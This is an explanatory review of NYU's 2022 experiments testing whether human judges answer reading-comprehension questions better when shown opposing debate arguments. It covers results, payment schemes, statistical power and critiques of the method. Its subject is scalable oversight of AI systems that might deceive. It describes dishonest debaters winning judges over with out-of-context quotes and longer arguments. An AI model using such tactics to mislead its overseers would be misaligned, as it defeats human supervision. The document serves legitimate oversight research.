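Parrish and colleagues' example question comes from the same story. In *Spaceman on a Spree* (Reynolds, 1963), Si Pond, the world's last trained space pilot, retires at thirty. His employers hold a banquet for him and give him a gold watch, hoping that he will change his mind. Instead, he goes to Manhattan to celebrate and orders a drink in the Kudos Room, a hotel bar known for its celebrities. A woman called Natalie snubs him until she notices his space pin and realises who he is.

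The question is "What clearly showed a sense humbleness presented by Si?" According to QuALITY, the correct answer is that he didn't know he would count as a celebrity in the Kudos Room. The wrong answer in the debate is his "quaint behavior" at the banquet.

The writer defending the correct answer argued that Si had dreamed of such a place while alone in his spacecraft, seemed taken aback when Natalie recognised him, and was as star-struck by her beauty as she was by his fame. The three snippets show Si enjoying his drink, the exchange about the pin, and Natalie's excitement at meeting him.

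The opposing writer argued that people in Si's profession expected a high standard of living and valued symbols of prestige, such as the watch. Si cared about neither and wanted only enough money for necessities. In the snippets, he decides to retire on a small income instead of making two or three more trips, and he would have liked a more "tangible" reward than a watch.

Every quotation is genuine, and a man who chooses a small income over a larger one does sound humble. But the argument is about what Si wants, not how he behaved at the banquet, which is what the answer describes. There, he accepts the watch and gives a halting speech while "grinning inwardly" because his employers can no longer make him fly. The last snippet also stops just before we learn that Si would have preferred more shares for his portfolio to the watch.

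The case for the correct answer has problems too. Si pins on his badge before going out because he thinks a bit of prestige will help, which a man unaware of his own fame would hardly do. The writer also missed the plainest evidence of humility. When Natalie admires his six trips into space, Si replies "modestly" that two were only to the Moon.

The version of the story in QuALITY is shortened and ends in the bar. In the full version, Natalie is an agent hired by Si's employers to part him from his savings, and her admiration is an act. The people who wrote and checked the question could not take this into account. A judge had 90 seconds to choose between two loosely argued readings of a character, and the official answer is itself open to dispute.

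### What the judges saw

The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had not read the stories. To qualify, they had to answer questions about five short passages, and 249 of the 400 people who took this test passed.

A judge could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer. What appeared next depended on the condition:

- **Passage only:** the full story.
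- **Passage and snippets:** the story, plus the quotations that the two writers had chosen.
- **Passage, snippets and arguments:** all of this, plus both arguments.

Judges could click on a snippet to jump to the highlighted text in the story, which made it easy to check a quotation in context. After 90 seconds, everything except the question and answers disappeared, and the judge had 30 more seconds to decide. The researchers counted a missing answer as wrong.

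Three workers judged each question in each condition. Over three rounds, every worker moved between conditions in a random, balanced order, and nobody judged the same question twice. Moving the workers mattered because they varied a lot in ability. If one condition had happened to get better readers, their skill could have looked like an effect of the arguments.

Judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, or $16.40 an hour for someone who takes 90 seconds per question and gets 65% right. They learned immediately whether they had been right.

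About a tenth of the questions were tests of attention. When workers saw only the passage, a quick keyword search could answer these questions. In the other two conditions, the researchers paired the wrong answer with an argument or snippets from a different question, so that anyone who looked at them would notice they were irrelevant. Among workers who had seen at least five such tests in a condition, the median score was 88.9%, and the researchers excluded the 6.2% of workers who did badly. Most of these workers were evidently trying, although an irrelevant argument is much easier to notice than a misleading one.

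### Snippets helped and arguments didn't

Judges were most accurate with the passage and snippets, less accurate when the arguments were added, and least accurate with the passage only. The order was the same whether the researchers counted questions that all three judges got right or those that at least two did.

Parrish and colleagues show the overall results in a chart, without percentages. Their appendix gives percentages for three groups of questions, according to how the wrong answer had qualified:

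| Who had singled out the wrong answer | Passage only | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The top row covers about half of the questions, so however the rest divide between the other two rows, overall accuracy must have been about 65–69% with the passage only, 73% with snippets, and 70–71% with snippets and arguments. By this estimate, the snippets raised accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 2 or 3.

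It isn't clear whether the arguments did this small amount of harm. The released questions alone account for about 4,400 judgments in each condition. If those judgments were independent, chance would typically shift the difference between two conditions by about one point, but they aren't, because each worker judged many questions. Parrish and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison and conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

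A large benefit is much harder to reconcile with these numbers. QuALITY's careful readers agreed with the official answers about 91% of the time, even with four options to choose from. Judges who read the arguments scored about 20 points lower, so the arguments had plenty of room to help.

The passage-only task (bottom row of the table) was much like the one QuALITY's hurried readers had done, so the researchers expected judges to do worst on questions that had fooled those readers. Instead, judges did worst on questions where only careful readers had singled out the wrong answer. Parrish and colleagues suggest that searching the text was easier because judges had twice as long and only two answers to choose from. They admit that this doesn't explain why accuracy was highest on the questions that had fooled only hurried readers.

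They also considered whether writers could make a better case for wrong answers that had tempted careful readers. They thought this unlikely, because accuracy on such questions was lower in all three conditions and the gap was no larger when judges saw arguments. The table only partly supports this. Accuracy was lower in the bottom row than in the top row by 5.5 points with the passage only, 1 point with snippets, and 4 points with snippets and arguments. The gap was larger with arguments than with snippets alone, as one would expect if an answer that tempts someone who has read the whole story is also easier to defend. But the appendix doesn't give the number of questions in each group, and differences this small could be chance.

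### How the judges used the arguments

Most judges answered before their time ran out. The median time was 69 seconds with the passage only, 54 seconds with snippets, and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments. The snippets evidently saved judges some searching.

Judges took only three seconds longer when they had the arguments. The two arguments about Si total about 170 words, which would take around 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. If most arguments were similar in length, judges must have skimmed them, skipped them, or read them instead of looking at the story.

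Some features of the arguments influenced judges without making them more accurate. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it defended. Arguments for correct and wrong answers were about equally long, so this preference didn't help judges choose correctly. Each additional snippet for an answer made judges 4.2 points more likely to choose it when they also saw arguments, and 2.8 points more likely when they didn't. When judges saw arguments, an answer with three snippets therefore had an advantage of about 8 points over an answer with one.

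Parrish and colleagues measured these effects against how often passage-only judges chose the same answers. This rules out that long arguments just happened to accompany answers people would have chosen anyway. It can't show whether judges responded to the amount of text or to its content, since a writer who finds better evidence may also quote more of it. The researchers also looked for words that distinguished successful arguments from unsuccessful ones and found nothing useful. The most common words in both were science fiction terms, such as "ship" and "planet".

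Workers' accuracy rose by about 4 points in every condition between their first ten questions and their last ten. They may have been getting used to the task or finding a moderately good strategy, but they didn't learn to make better use of the arguments in particular. Workers who spent longer on each question were no more accurate than those who answered quickly.

Afterwards, the group surveyed workers who had judged at least ten questions in each condition, and 91 of the 102 eligible workers replied. Those who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who didn't, in both conditions that included snippets. Accuracy did not differ significantly between those who said they read the arguments and those who didn't. The survey relied on workers' own accounts, and careful workers may be more likely both to read the snippets and to answer correctly.

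The researchers also used the survey to ask about trust in the arguments. Of the 91 workers, 51 said they used the arguments, and 21 said they had ignored them from the start or stopped using them after finding them too misleading. The researchers couldn't classify the other 19 workers' answers. Workers who distrusted the arguments were about as accurate as those who used them.

Judges had reason to distrust the arguments, since one of every two defended a wrong answer, but Parrish and colleagues hadn't intended people to stop reading them. When some judges ignore the arguments, the experiment underestimates the effect on those who don't, but only modestly. If a quarter of the judges ignored the arguments, an 8-point gain among the rest would still have raised the average by 6 points, but the average didn't rise.

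### Would more time have helped?

The researchers had tested other time limits during a pilot. While the writers were still producing arguments, a separate group of 55 Mechanical Turk workers judged the arguments, with five judges for each question. Their verdicts determined the writers' bonuses. The time limit was 60 seconds at first. Several judges complained that they couldn't read the arguments in that time, so the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half of the questions in the second round. In the third round, judges had 90 seconds for half of the questions and 120 for the other half.

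The paper gives two different accounts of how the time limit affected accuracy. In the main text, Parrish and colleagues write that limits between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference, and that people were slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. In the appendix, they write that accuracy rose with longer limits, most of all when judges saw only the passage. Both could be true if the rise came between 60 and 90 seconds, but Parrish and colleagues don't say so.

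In both accounts, the researchers conclude that a lack of time to read the arguments doesn't explain the result. The pilot only weakly supports this, because the longer limits came in later rounds, when the judges had more practice and the writers had received feedback on what persuaded people. Two minutes is also very short; OpenAI had allowed its judges up to 10. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have rushed with 120 seconds just as they did with 60, and that the time limit made the task more artificial than the team would have liked.

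### What the researchers concluded

Parrish and colleagues didn't think they had refuted debate. They call the experiment limited in scope and "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of presenting both sides. They still thought it likely that explanations would help people with some tasks under some conditions, and noted that courts have long relied on opposing arguments. (A footnote adds that nobody should use their method in an actual courtroom.)

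The judges' distrust led the researchers to ask whether it is a mistake to show people misleading arguments at all. They answered that language models already give people false information, often with a convincing explanation. A person who sees two opposing cases at least knows that one must be wrong, while a person who sees a single confident explanation has no such warning. This is a fair point about the risks of relying on AI systems, but it doesn't show that the warning improves anyone's judgment, and it didn't improve the judges' judgment in this experiment.

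Their main explanation for the result was that each writer defended an answer without seeing the other's argument, so nobody pointed out the weaknesses in the opposing case. On the question about Si, for example, a reply would have let the writer defending the correct answer object that the other writer never described Si's behaviour at the banquet, and quote the line about him grinning inwardly. Instead, the judge had to notice the omission and find that line without help before the timer ran out.

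The judges did no better with the two arguments than with the quotations alone. This experiment tested whether people can choose between two prepared arguments. It couldn't test the 2018 proposal's central claim, that lies are harder to tell than to refute, because nobody had a chance to refute anything. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need several turns to be useful. Later the same year, the group tried this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hiring new writers to attack the existing arguments.

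## Did adding replies help, and did judges know when they were unsure?

In October 2022, Parrish and colleagues reported a second experiment, in which new writers wrote critical replies to the arguments from the first. Judges now had more time and could decline to answer when unsure. Judges were no more accurate with the arguments and replies than with the quotations alone.

Parrish and colleagues presented the study at a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. They let judges abstain because a wrong answer can do much more damage than no answer when the stakes are high. If judges can tell when a debate hasn't settled a question, people could set those cases aside, and debate could be useful even if it often fails.

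### Writing the replies

The group again recruited on Upwork. It received 32 proposals and offered 15 people a paid trial, which 14 completed. Each wrote 15 replies about one story, and two graders scored how convincing each reply was, how useful its snippets were, and whether it answered the original argument. Parrish and colleagues write in the main text that they invited the best 10 to continue, but in the appendix that they hired 12.

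For each question, a writer with access to the whole story and both opening arguments replied to one of the arguments. Writers could add new snippets. Their instructions were to respond to that argument instead of making a new case for their own answer.

Writers earned $18 per story plus an average of $7.20 in bonuses, which depended on the verdicts of judges in a pilot. A writer defending a correct answer earned 20 cents for each judge who chose it, while a writer defending a wrong answer earned 75 cents for each judge who chose it or abstained. Writers defending wrong answers could therefore earn the bonus just by leaving a judge too unsure to choose. Barnes had worried that dishonest debaters in OpenAI's debates might similarly settle for a draw.

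The writers were replying to other people's arguments, and they saw only the opening arguments, not each other's replies. Nobody answered the replies.

### Were the aliens bounty hunters?

Parrish and colleagues illustrate the task with the randomly chosen question "What is the main concern of the alien ship?" It comes from *The Snare* (Smith, 1956), in which two couples living on the Moon climb into a huge metal object that is thousands of years old. The door closes and the ship takes off. The machine controlling it explains that its masters are curious about humans and want to examine them. One passenger, a pilot called Kane, realises that the machine can't restrain anyone and that its masters want the passengers undamaged. He starts to strangle the narrator and threatens to kill everybody, and the machine agrees to take them back to the Moon.

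The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver the passengers unharmed to its master, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters pursuing them.

The writer defending the correct answer quoted passages in which the machine begs Kane not to hurt himself, admits that it would fail if the passengers arrived dead, and decides to turn back. The writer also correctly pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

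The opposing writer claimed that Kane hints at bounty hunters, since they typically want their captives unharmed. The supporting snippet ends after Kane repeats the machine's remark about its masters and asks, "What does that indicate to you?" In the story, Kane goes on to explain that the machine seems to have a conscience, which he plans to exploit, so he isn't speculating about who its masters are.

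In the second turn, the dishonest debater called the honest argument "deceptive" for leaving out the masters' ill intent, and claimed that the masters had set a trap for these particular people. The debater quoted Kane twice. Kane grunts the first quotation, "The end of the line", when he reaches a blank wall at the end of a corridor. The second, "like rabbits in a snare", does describe a trap, but the aliens set it for whoever might turn up, when humans still lived in caves.

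In reply, the honest debater repeated that there are no bounty hunters and quoted both Kane and the machine saying that the masters want to study the passengers. This answers the opposing argument well. But the debater also claimed that nobody ever calls the passengers captives, although Kane complains that "we'll be prisoners" when they arrive.

With a third turn, the dishonest debater could have pointed out that mistake, and the honest debater could have shown where "The end of the line" comes from. Instead, the judge had to click on the snippet and read the surrounding text to find out.

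### Better judges with more time

The first experiment had used Mechanical Turk workers, but this time the group hired judges on Upwork, where 144 people applied. Applicants wrote a short paragraph on whether logic or evidence helps more in assessing an argument, and a short persuasive story about their favourite fruit. The group hired 32, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors.

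In a pilot, these judges answered first without seeing the story, again after the second turn, and a third time after up to five minutes with the story. The 16 most accurate at the last stage went on to the main experiment.

The time limit also came from the pilot. Three quarters of these judges' responses took at most 101 seconds with the first-turn material, and at most 195 seconds once they had the story. These add up to about five minutes, which became the limit for each judgment. That is more than three times what judges had in the first experiment and plenty of time for two short arguments, but not enough to read a whole story.

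Judges answered each question twice, first with the story, the snippets and the opening arguments, then with the replies and any new snippets as well. In the baseline, they had only the story and snippets. Parrish and colleagues had already found that snippets help, so they didn't repeat the condition with the story alone.

### Paying judges to admit doubt

Judges answered on a seven-position slider. The middle position meant abstaining, and the three positions on either side meant slight, moderate or complete confidence in that side's answer. The group first used a payment scheme with a weak incentive to abstain, and later one with a strong incentive. The table shows how many cents a judge gained or lost on each question.

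| Slider position | Weak incentive: right | Weak incentive: wrong | Strong incentive: right | Strong incentive: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely confident | +60 | −60 | +45 | −55 |
| Moderately confident | +45 | −30 | +40 | −33 |
| Slightly confident | +30 | −5 | +35 | −17 |
| Abstain | +15 | +15 | +20 | +20 |

Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of being right under the first scheme. A slightly confident answer earns an average of 0.30 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.16 dollars, compared with 0.15 dollars for abstaining. Complete confidence earns only 0.60 × 0.6 − 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.12 dollars. At 70%, complete confidence is the best choice, earning an average of 0.24 dollars. Judges therefore earn the most on average by abstaining when they are less than about 60% sure, and by claiming complete confidence once they are about 70% sure.

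The judges were more confident than the researchers had expected. Twenty-eight judges answered a survey about the pilot, and several said they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to appear indecisive, or because they thought their job was to pick the answer that sounded more correct.

The group then changed the payments so that judges who were less than about 75% sure would earn more on average by abstaining, and only those at least about 85% sure would earn the most by claiming complete confidence. For example, a judge with a 65% chance of being right would now earn an average of about 17 cents for a slightly confident answer and 20 cents for abstaining. The researchers also told judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong, and that nobody would lose the job for abstaining often.

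These messages make it hard to say how much of the later change in behaviour was due to money. By then the judges also had more practice, and they learned after each question how much they had earned.

### No gain from arguments or replies

The table shows the results as percentages. The last column, which leaves out abstentions, is calculated from the others.

| Incentive to abstain | Turn | What judges saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when they answered |
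|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | First | Story and snippets | 74.8 | 17.1 | 8.0 | 81.4 |
| Weak | First | Story, snippets and arguments | 72.8 | 20.4 | 6.8 | 78.1 |
| Weak | Second | Story and snippets | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 81.0 |
| Weak | Second | Story, snippets, arguments and replies | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 77.7 |
| Strong | First | Story and snippets | 63.3 | 13.7 | 23.0 | 82.2 |
| Strong | First | Story, snippets and arguments | 60.6 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 82.0 |
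| Strong | Second | Story and snippets | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 83.0 |
| Strong | Second | Story, snippets, arguments and replies | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 82.9 |

When the incentive to abstain was weak, judges who saw the opening arguments were right slightly less often and wrong slightly more often than judges who saw only the story and snippets. Of the questions they answered, judges with the arguments got 78.1% right, compared with 81.4% for judges without them. Adding replies didn't close this gap of about 3 percentage points. When the incentive was strong, there was almost no gap after either the opening arguments or the replies.

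Leaving out abstentions, seeing arguments had no statistically significant effect on judges' accuracy. Neither did the turn (first or second), the payment scheme, or any combination of the three factors. Parrish and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which tests several influences on an average at once.

The experiment therefore doesn't establish that debate harms judges. Arguments may still have an effect, since a test with so few judges could easily miss a difference of a few points.

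The failure of the replies is more informative than the small gap because it counts against the researchers' main explanation for the first experiment's result, which was that nobody could point out the weaknesses in the opposing case. If that had been the main obstacle, judges should have improved once they read the replies. With the weak incentive, the share of right answers fell from 72.8% to 72.2%. With the strong incentive, it rose by 4.1 points, but it also rose by 3.4 points among judges who had no replies to read, probably because of the additional time and snippets.

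The judges were right on about 80% of the questions they chose to answer, well below the accuracy of people who read the QuALITY passages carefully.

### Did judges abstain on the right questions?

With the weak incentive, arguments made judges more likely to be confidently wrong and less likely to be confidently right. With the strong incentive, judges who read arguments were slightly less likely to be either. When Parrish and colleagues analysed all seven slider positions, only the payment scheme had a significant effect. (The statistics they report imply that this test covered 13 judges, although 16 had gone on to the main experiment.)

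The payments clearly made judges more cautious, but caution is useful only if judges hold back mainly on questions they would have got wrong, giving up few right answers for each mistake they avoid.

Judges who saw no arguments were not good at telling when they were unsure. In the first turn, the stronger incentive raised their abstentions from 8.0% to 23.0%. Right answers fell by 11.5 points and wrong answers by 3.4, so the judges lost more than three right answers for each mistake avoided, compared with about four if they had abstained at random. Their accuracy on the questions they answered therefore rose only from 81.4% to 82.2%.

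Judges who saw arguments and replies were better than the other group at abstaining when they would have been wrong. In the second turn, their right answers fell by 7.5 points and their wrong answers by 7.4, so they lost about one right answer for each mistake they avoided. If they had abstained at random, they would have lost more than three. This is why the gap between the two groups disappeared when the incentive was strong.

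Reading both sides may have helped judges notice which questions were doubtful, which would be a benefit of debate even without any gain in accuracy. But these comparisons were between earlier rounds and later ones, after the judges had practised and received new instructions. The analysis of variance also found no reliable evidence that the effect of arguments depended on the payment scheme.

Even with arguments, replies and a strong reason to abstain, judges were wrong on about 17% of the questions they answered, so abstaining removed only some of the mistakes. These errors don't necessarily show overconfidence, because the scheme rewarded judges for answering whenever they were about 75% sure.

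In later experiments, Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities and scored them with a logarithmic rule, like the one OpenAI had considered for debaters. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident in their final answer, they were right 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in debates but overconfident after hearing a single adviser.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study in which people judged claims about COVID-19, also compared debate with a single adviser. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with a single adviser and by 9.9% with a debate. Debate seems to raise confidence in a wrong answer less than a single adviser does, but a judge's confidence is still a poor sign that the answer is right.

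### Were the arguments good enough?

If the replies had been weak, the experiment would have been a poor test of debate. To check their quality, four of the researchers read four randomly chosen stories and rated every argument and reply about them from 1 to 10, with two people rating each one. They based the scores on whether the writer could have made a more convincing case for the assigned answer, so a false argument could get a high score if it was about the best one available.

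| | Defending the correct answer | Defending the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening argument | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Reply | 7.9 | 7.1 |

All four average ratings are above 7, so the writers seem to have done a reasonable job. The honest side's lead grew from 0.3 points in the opening arguments to 0.8 in the replies, which is consistent with lies being easier to refute than to tell. However, two raters typically differed by 1.3 to 1.8 points on the same text, and the raters were rating materials from their own experiment. Any advantage the honest replies had didn't make the judges more accurate.

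The researchers also worried that writers might ignore the opposing argument and just write a better version of their own side's opening argument, since bonuses depended only on which answer judges chose. This was uncommon. Raters judged that 90% of the replies defending correct answers and 85% of those defending wrong answers clearly responded to the opposing argument.

A reply can address an argument without refuting it. In the alien-ship debate, for example, the dishonest reply responds directly to the honest argument with a quotation about a corridor.

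In the survey about the pilot, most judges described general strategies, such as looking for logical inconsistencies or asking which argument made the most sense. Many relied on the snippets, mainly to rule answers out. Several said they preferred the answer with the more detailed argument, which a dishonest writer can easily exploit.

### Factual and interpretive questions

The researchers looked more closely at the tactics writers used on five questions from each of the four stories. They found at least two kinds of question, which called for very different arguments.

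On factual questions, one answer was clearly right and the other was false. Honest writers built their case on the relevant facts in the text, while dishonest writers took facts out of context or lied. Parrish and colleagues thought this put dishonest writers at a strong disadvantage. The alien-ship question is a factual one because the bounty hunters don't exist.

Dishonest writers had a much better chance on interpretive questions, such as what the mood of a story is. Both answers could be partly right, with one better or more complete than the other. Several raters thought these questions were debatable, so a reply may have no lie to expose.

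Parrish and colleagues suspected that interpretive questions made the task especially difficult for debate. This is plausible, but they don't report judges' accuracy separately for factual and interpretive questions. If they were right, replies should have helped on factual questions and done little or nothing on interpretive ones. If replies failed on both, the ambiguity of the stories would be a much weaker explanation.

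### A broad conclusion and a narrower one

In their abstract, Parrish and colleagues conclude that "debate is not a helpful format" for reading comprehension questions. That sentence is repeated more often than the paper's details. For example, BlueDot Impact includes it in the description of its podcast version of the paper.

The researchers are more careful in the paper's conclusion, where they write that the advantages of debate "may not translate" to reading comprehension, and that it might still help in other settings, such as highly technical tasks. OpenAI's physics debates had given little reason to expect debate to help with such tasks. The researchers also say debate could harm accuracy when judges have no strong reason to abstain, though they acknowledge in their results that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

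The data support a narrower claim than the abstract's. Adding two short arguments and one reply to each did not measurably improve accuracy when judges could search the story for five minutes at a time and already had quotations chosen by both sides.

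## Did the negative results come from debate or from the way it was tested?

A debate experiment can fail because people can't tell which side is lying, or because the researchers set up a poor test. The NYU group's 2022 experiments differed from the 2018 proposal in several ways, any of which might explain why the arguments didn't help the judges. The data rule out only some of these explanations.

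### How small an effect could NYU have detected?

The first experiment was large enough to detect a modest benefit. Parrish and colleagues collected 4,416 judgments of the released questions in each condition. When accuracy is near 72%, the standard error of the difference between two conditions, which measures how much that difference typically varies by chance, is

√(2 × 0.72 × 0.28 / 4,416) ≈ 0.0096,

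or about 1 percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, researchers need one about 2.8 times the standard error, which here is just under 3 points.

That calculation treats every judgment as independent, but 194 workers made more than 13,000 judgments, and only 102 of those workers judged at least ten questions in every condition. Judgments by the same person tend to be alike, and so do judgments of the same question. If they were equivalent to only a third as many independent judgments, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the smallest detectable effect nearly 5. That may be too pessimistic, since the same questions appeared in every condition, so a hard question lowers accuracy in all of them and has less effect on the differences between them.

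Even then, the group had a good chance of detecting a gain as large as the 5 to 8 points judges got from the snippets. Because judges scored 2 or 3 points lower with the arguments than without them, a true gain of even 2 points is unlikely.

The second experiment had much less statistical power. It had 16 judges, and the main analysis of confidence seems to have included only 13. Suppose each of the 13 answered 100 questions with arguments and 100 without, and was right about 80% of the time. The difference between a judge's two scores would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points from chance alone. The average gain would have to be about 5 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 7 points with 50 questions in each condition.

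Judges had little room to improve. With the weak incentive to abstain, those who saw no arguments were already right on 81% of the questions they answered, and people who read the stories carefully agree with the official answers about 90% of the time. Under these assumptions, the researchers could expect to detect a benefit from debate only if it closed at least half of that gap. The second experiment therefore can't rule out a small or moderate benefit from replies.

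### Judges could skim the story

In 2023, Michael and colleagues offered their own explanation of the earlier results. Their team included Samuel Bowman, who had worked on both 2022 studies, and Vishakh Padmakumar, who had worked on the second. They suspected that the snippets and arguments told judges little that they couldn't learn by skimming the story, so judges paid little attention to the arguments. (They give the time limit as 90 seconds for both experiments. In the second it was five minutes per judgment, which left even more time to skim.)

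Several details suggest that the experiments partly tested how well judges could search a text. In the first experiment, workers who did well with only the story also tended to do well when they had the arguments (correlation 0.43). Parrish and colleagues thought some people were better at working out which words to search for. In the second experiment, the group chose its 16 judges by their accuracy after they had seen the story, which favours skill at finding things in a text over skill at judging arguments. In that experiment's pilot, these judges typically spent just over two minutes on the arguments, replies and snippets, then almost two minutes on the story once they could open it.

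However, judges who had only the story were still more than 20 points less accurate than careful readers. A small gap between judge and debaters can't explain why the arguments didn't reduce that difference at all, though it may explain why judges had little reason to work through an argument when they could search the text.

The pilot could have helped settle this, because judges gave two verdicts before they could open the story. But Parrish and colleagues report how long the judges took at each stage, not how often they were right.

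### The baseline included the debaters' evidence

In both experiments, the main baseline gave judges the snippets that the two opposing writers had picked. Choosing evidence is a large part of what a debater does, so the comparison measured only what the writers' prose added.

The first experiment's result reverses with a different baseline. Judges who saw the snippets and arguments were about 2 to 4 points more accurate than judges who had only the story, which could count as a small success if you consider the snippets part of the debate. The second experiment had no story-only condition, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

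The NYU group had a good reason for its choice, because if judges do as well with quotations alone, a developer could show people the quotations and leave out the misleading arguments. But the experiments don't show whether the quotations were useful because opponents had picked them. To test that, the group would have needed another condition with the same number of quotations chosen by a neutral reader. In the earlier study by Perez and colleagues, sentences picked by someone who favoured no answer helped readers about as much as sentences picked by competing programs. If the same is true of long stories, the gain from quotations isn't evidence for debate either.

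### Nobody had to answer a challenge

When the first paper appeared, Bowman wrote online that single-turn debate would need an extremely careful judge, and that the time limit made such care difficult. He expected debates with several turns to be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence them. The second experiment added a turn, but judges still couldn't ask questions.

Michael and colleagues think the fixed length also made the arguments worse, because the writers of the replies knew that nobody would answer them. In the debate about the alien ship, the dishonest writer could present a remark about a blank wall as evidence of a trap without having to defend it. If the judge can always ask for another round, a debater may leave out a misleading quotation, expecting the opponent to expose it. The option of another round could therefore improve the arguments even when the judge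 doesn't use it.

The number of turns alone probably matters less. When Michael and colleagues later let judges decide when to stop, debates lasted only 2.7 rounds on average. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a study of AI debaters with an AI judge, found that the judge was equally accurate after one turn and after two. In the one-turn debates, the judge also became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, even though the debaters couldn't respond to each other. This shows that debate can be useful without a rebuttal, but we can't infer how people would have done, because an AI judge doesn't get bored or skip the arguments to save time.

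Letting judges ask questions isn't enough by itself, either. OpenAI's free-text debates failed even when capable judges could talk to the debaters for about an hour. Those judges had to follow unfamiliar physics and had no story to check claims against. The NYU judges could check claims but couldn't question the debaters. By 2022, neither group had published a test that let judges do both, apart from OpenAI's brief trial with hidden texts, for which the team gave no results.

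### Writers and judges had little training

The 14 writers in the first experiment had a lot of practice. They wrote an average of 210 of the released arguments each, and between rounds they saw how many judges each argument had persuaded. But they never argued against a live opponent, and they mostly learned how to persuade workers who were judging in a hurry.

Judges became slightly more accurate with practice, mostly after their first 20 questions, but they improved no more with the arguments than without them. A few dozen more questions therefore probably wouldn't have changed the result.

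Months of training might have changed the results. Bowman said in a talk about the NYU group's later work that the student debaters came in for several hours a week over several months and discussed with the researchers how to debate carefully. Nobody in the 2022 experiments had anything like that preparation, so we can't tell from those results how well people would do with training.

### Some questions had two defensible answers

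Some of NYU's questions had two reasonable answers, but there would have to be a great many of them to hide a large benefit.

Suppose one question in five is a toss-up, which judges get right half the time whatever they see. In the first experiment, overall accuracy was about 73% when judges saw only snippets and 71% when they also saw arguments. Their accuracy on the clear questions would then have been about 79% with snippets alone and 76% with arguments added, so the arguments still didn't help. If the arguments had raised accuracy on the clear questions by 10 points, overall accuracy would have risen by 8, and the group would almost certainly have noticed.

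Ambiguous questions could hide a smaller benefit if the arguments made judges worse at answering them. A 5-point gain on the clear questions would disappear from the overall average if accuracy on the ambiguous ones fell from 50% to 30%. The NYU group released the judges' verdicts along with the arguments from the first experiment, so other researchers could sort the questions into factual and interpretive ones and check whether this happened.

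The problem persisted when Michael and colleagues chose their questions more carefully. Their debaters rated 10% of the questions as completely arguable and another 3% as having a doubtful or wrong official answer. The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would agree with the official answers only about 92.5% of the time.

### People may be bad at weighing arguments

One possible explanation is that the tests were fair enough and people are poor judges, and some of the evidence fits this. NYU's judges favoured longer arguments whether or not they were right, and gained nothing from honest replies, even though the researchers had rated these higher than the dishonest ones. OpenAI's judges were smart and motivated, but they weren't reliable either.

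Each of these failures has another possible cause. OpenAI's honest debaters were experts and sometimes couldn't find the flaw themselves, so judges couldn't be expected to find it. NYU's judges were short of time and could search the text instead of relying on the arguments. To show that human judges are the problem, researchers would have to find that well-trained judges still choose the dishonest debater when given enough time and a good honest argument. None of the 2019–2022 experiments tested this systematically.

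Bowman still considered the question open at the end of 2023. He asked whether people keep making mistakes on some topics or types of argument, however often someone corrects them. If so, he said, this could undermine the whole approach. He thought the question fell between established scientific fields and that there was little good evidence either way.

### Two standards of success

The two groups also meant different things by failure. OpenAI wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, but didn't measure how well they would have done without a debate. NYU tested whether judges did significantly better with arguments than without them, and didn't set a target accuracy.

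In a 2025 discussion of prover-estimator debate, Barnes said she favoured experiments with well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She wanted researchers to test whether judges reach the correct answer very reliably, not just whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Testing for a small margin takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed that OpenAI's experiments had met a higher standard than some later ones. He also said that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

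Sample-size calculations support Barnes. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 75% to 80%, researchers need about 1,100 judgments in each condition. Julian Michael, who led NYU's later experiment, estimated that one human debate takes about two person-hours, so the debates alone would take about 2,200. Testing a method against a high target takes far fewer debates. Twenty careful debates are enough to show that a method isn't close to 95% accuracy, because judges who are really right 70% of the time have less than a 1% chance of getting at least 19 out of 20 right.

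Without a baseline, we can't tell how much the debate helped. In NYU's first experiment, judges who read the arguments were right about 71% of the time, which was 21 points better than guessing but slightly worse than judges did with the snippets alone. A score of 95% could be just as misleading if the judges would have reached 94% by reading a few quotations.

OpenAI used hard puzzles and screened its judges, which made the judges less likely to succeed unaided, but neither step shows how much a single explanation would have helped them.

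Researchers can use both standards if the effect is large. They need only about 50 judgments in each condition to tell 75% accuracy from 95%, so they have time for long debates and careful judges. If they need a thousand judgments to see any difference, debate probably adds too little for anyone to rely on it to supervise a system that might deceive them.

### NYU's new plan

OpenAI's team had moved away from human experiments after 2020, but the NYU group continued them. It began piloting a new format in the fall of 2022, around the time the two-turn paper came out. By 2023 this work was part of a joint research plan with Anthropic, the AI company where Bowman also worked. In his slides, Bowman credits the plan to himself and Tamera Lanham, a colleague there.

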